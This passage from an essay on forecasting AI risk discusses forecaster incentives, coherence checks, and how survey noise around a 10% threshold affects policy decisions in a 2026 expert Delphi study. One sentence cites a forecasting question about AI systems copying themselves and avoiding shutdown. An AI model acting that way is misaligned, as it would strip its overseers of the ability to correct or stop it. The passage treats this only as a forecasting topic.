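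A forecaster who knows something the other group doesn't has a reason to leave it out of their forecast. Karger and colleagues answer that large teams will find most useful facts. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of discovering something, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. But if each has a 1% chance of finding an obscure technical result, the chance that they all miss it is 61%. An expert who understands a new danger before anyone else would then do better by leaving it out.

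Narayanan and Kapoor point out that anyone can now look up the medians from the 2022 tournament, so future forecasters may start from those numbers and adjust them slightly. Successive tournaments would then produce similar medians, and reciprocal scores would improve, even if the first medians were badly wrong.

### Early indicators and coherence

Forecasters can earn accuracy scores on short-range questions related to a long-range risk, such as whether an AI system will be able to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. The scores show who predicted these outcomes correctly, but not whether the outcomes are related to extinction in the way the forecasters think.

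An alarming indicator may also contribute little to a current estimate if it is unlikely to occur. In the 2023 project, sceptics said their estimate of AI risk would rise from 0.1% to 1% if an independent evaluator found that AI had those abilities. But they gave this only about a 1% chance, so that possibility accounted for less than 0.01 percentage points of their current estimate. Such a question is still worth asking, because a positive answer would increase their estimate tenfold.

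Coherence checks identify sets of answers that cannot all be right. Unlike reciprocal scoring, they can expose an error without relying on other people's estimates. Suppose someone gives a 5% chance of extinction from AI but only a 3% chance of extinction from any cause. Changing both answers to 4% would lower the total squared error whether humanity survived, died out because of AI or died out for another reason.

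The improvement is usually very small, however. If humanity survives, the squared error in this example falls only from 0.0034 to 0.0032. The check also doesn't test the overall level of the estimates, since someone who gives 0.0005% and 0.001% passes as easily as someone who gives 50% and 90%. Coherent estimates avoid certain errors, but they can still be inaccurate or disagree with each other.

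### When volatility changes a decision

A recent study of AI risks shows why the same amount of noise can matter for one decision and not for another. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi survey of 272 experts, run in late 2025. The experts judged how likely each of 24 types of AI risk was to cause a catastrophe by 2030, and gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance if companies and governments continued as usual.

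Their definition of catastrophe was much broader than extinction or the death of 10% of humanity. It included more than a million deaths, losses of over $100 billion, or comparable damage to things such as democracy or privacy. The categories also overlap, and MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against combining them into one figure. Treating 18 risks of 10% as independent would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe, a figure the study does not support.

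According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, most established risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable and require action. An official might use 10% as a cut-off. The last column below shows how often a repeat of the study, with a new panel of the same size and no change in expert opinion, would give a figure under 10%. These are rough calculations from the published confidence intervals.

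| Type of risk | Estimate, with 95% interval | Estimate with practical safeguards | Chance that a repeat falls below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% | Under 0.1% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% | 1% |
| Centralised power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% | 4% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% | 3% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% | 20% |

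The estimate for dangerous capabilities could vary by several percentage points without affecting the official's decision. The estimate for false information is about equally noisy, but it is so close to the cut-off that a new panel would reverse the decision about one time in five.

The estimates are even more sensitive when they assume practical safeguards. Five of the 24 risks remained above 10%, all at 11% or 12%, and AI acting against human goals was just below at 9%. If these estimates have similar sampling errors, a repeat could easily put three or seven risks above 10%. Saeri and colleagues describe 10% as a reference level and say that small changes to their scale could move some risks across it. They had already made one such change after a pilot, raising the financial threshold for a catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion.

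An estimate that crosses a threshold may do little harm. If 10% is the point at which a programme's benefits equal its costs, a programme for an 11% risk is only slightly better than no programme, so a wrong decision loses little. The harm comes from repeatedly starting and stopping, or from a rule that imposes large duties at exactly 10%. An official can reduce the switching by starting a programme when the estimate rises above 12% and ending it only when the estimate falls below 8%. For a risk with a settled value of 10% and the same noise as the false-information estimate, each new survey would then reverse the decision about a fifth of the time, instead of half the time.

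Neither the confidence intervals nor a gap between thresholds protects against an error the whole panel shares. Some experts nominated themselves, and each rated only risks within their own expertise, which they may have found especially worrying. Saeri and colleagues report that the panel's estimates are within a factor of ten of those on forecasting platforms. That is close agreement for this field, but correcting a tenfold overestimate would reduce even the highest estimate from 21.5% to about 2%, far below the cut-off. If the panel did make that error, a second panel recruited in the same way would probably make it too.
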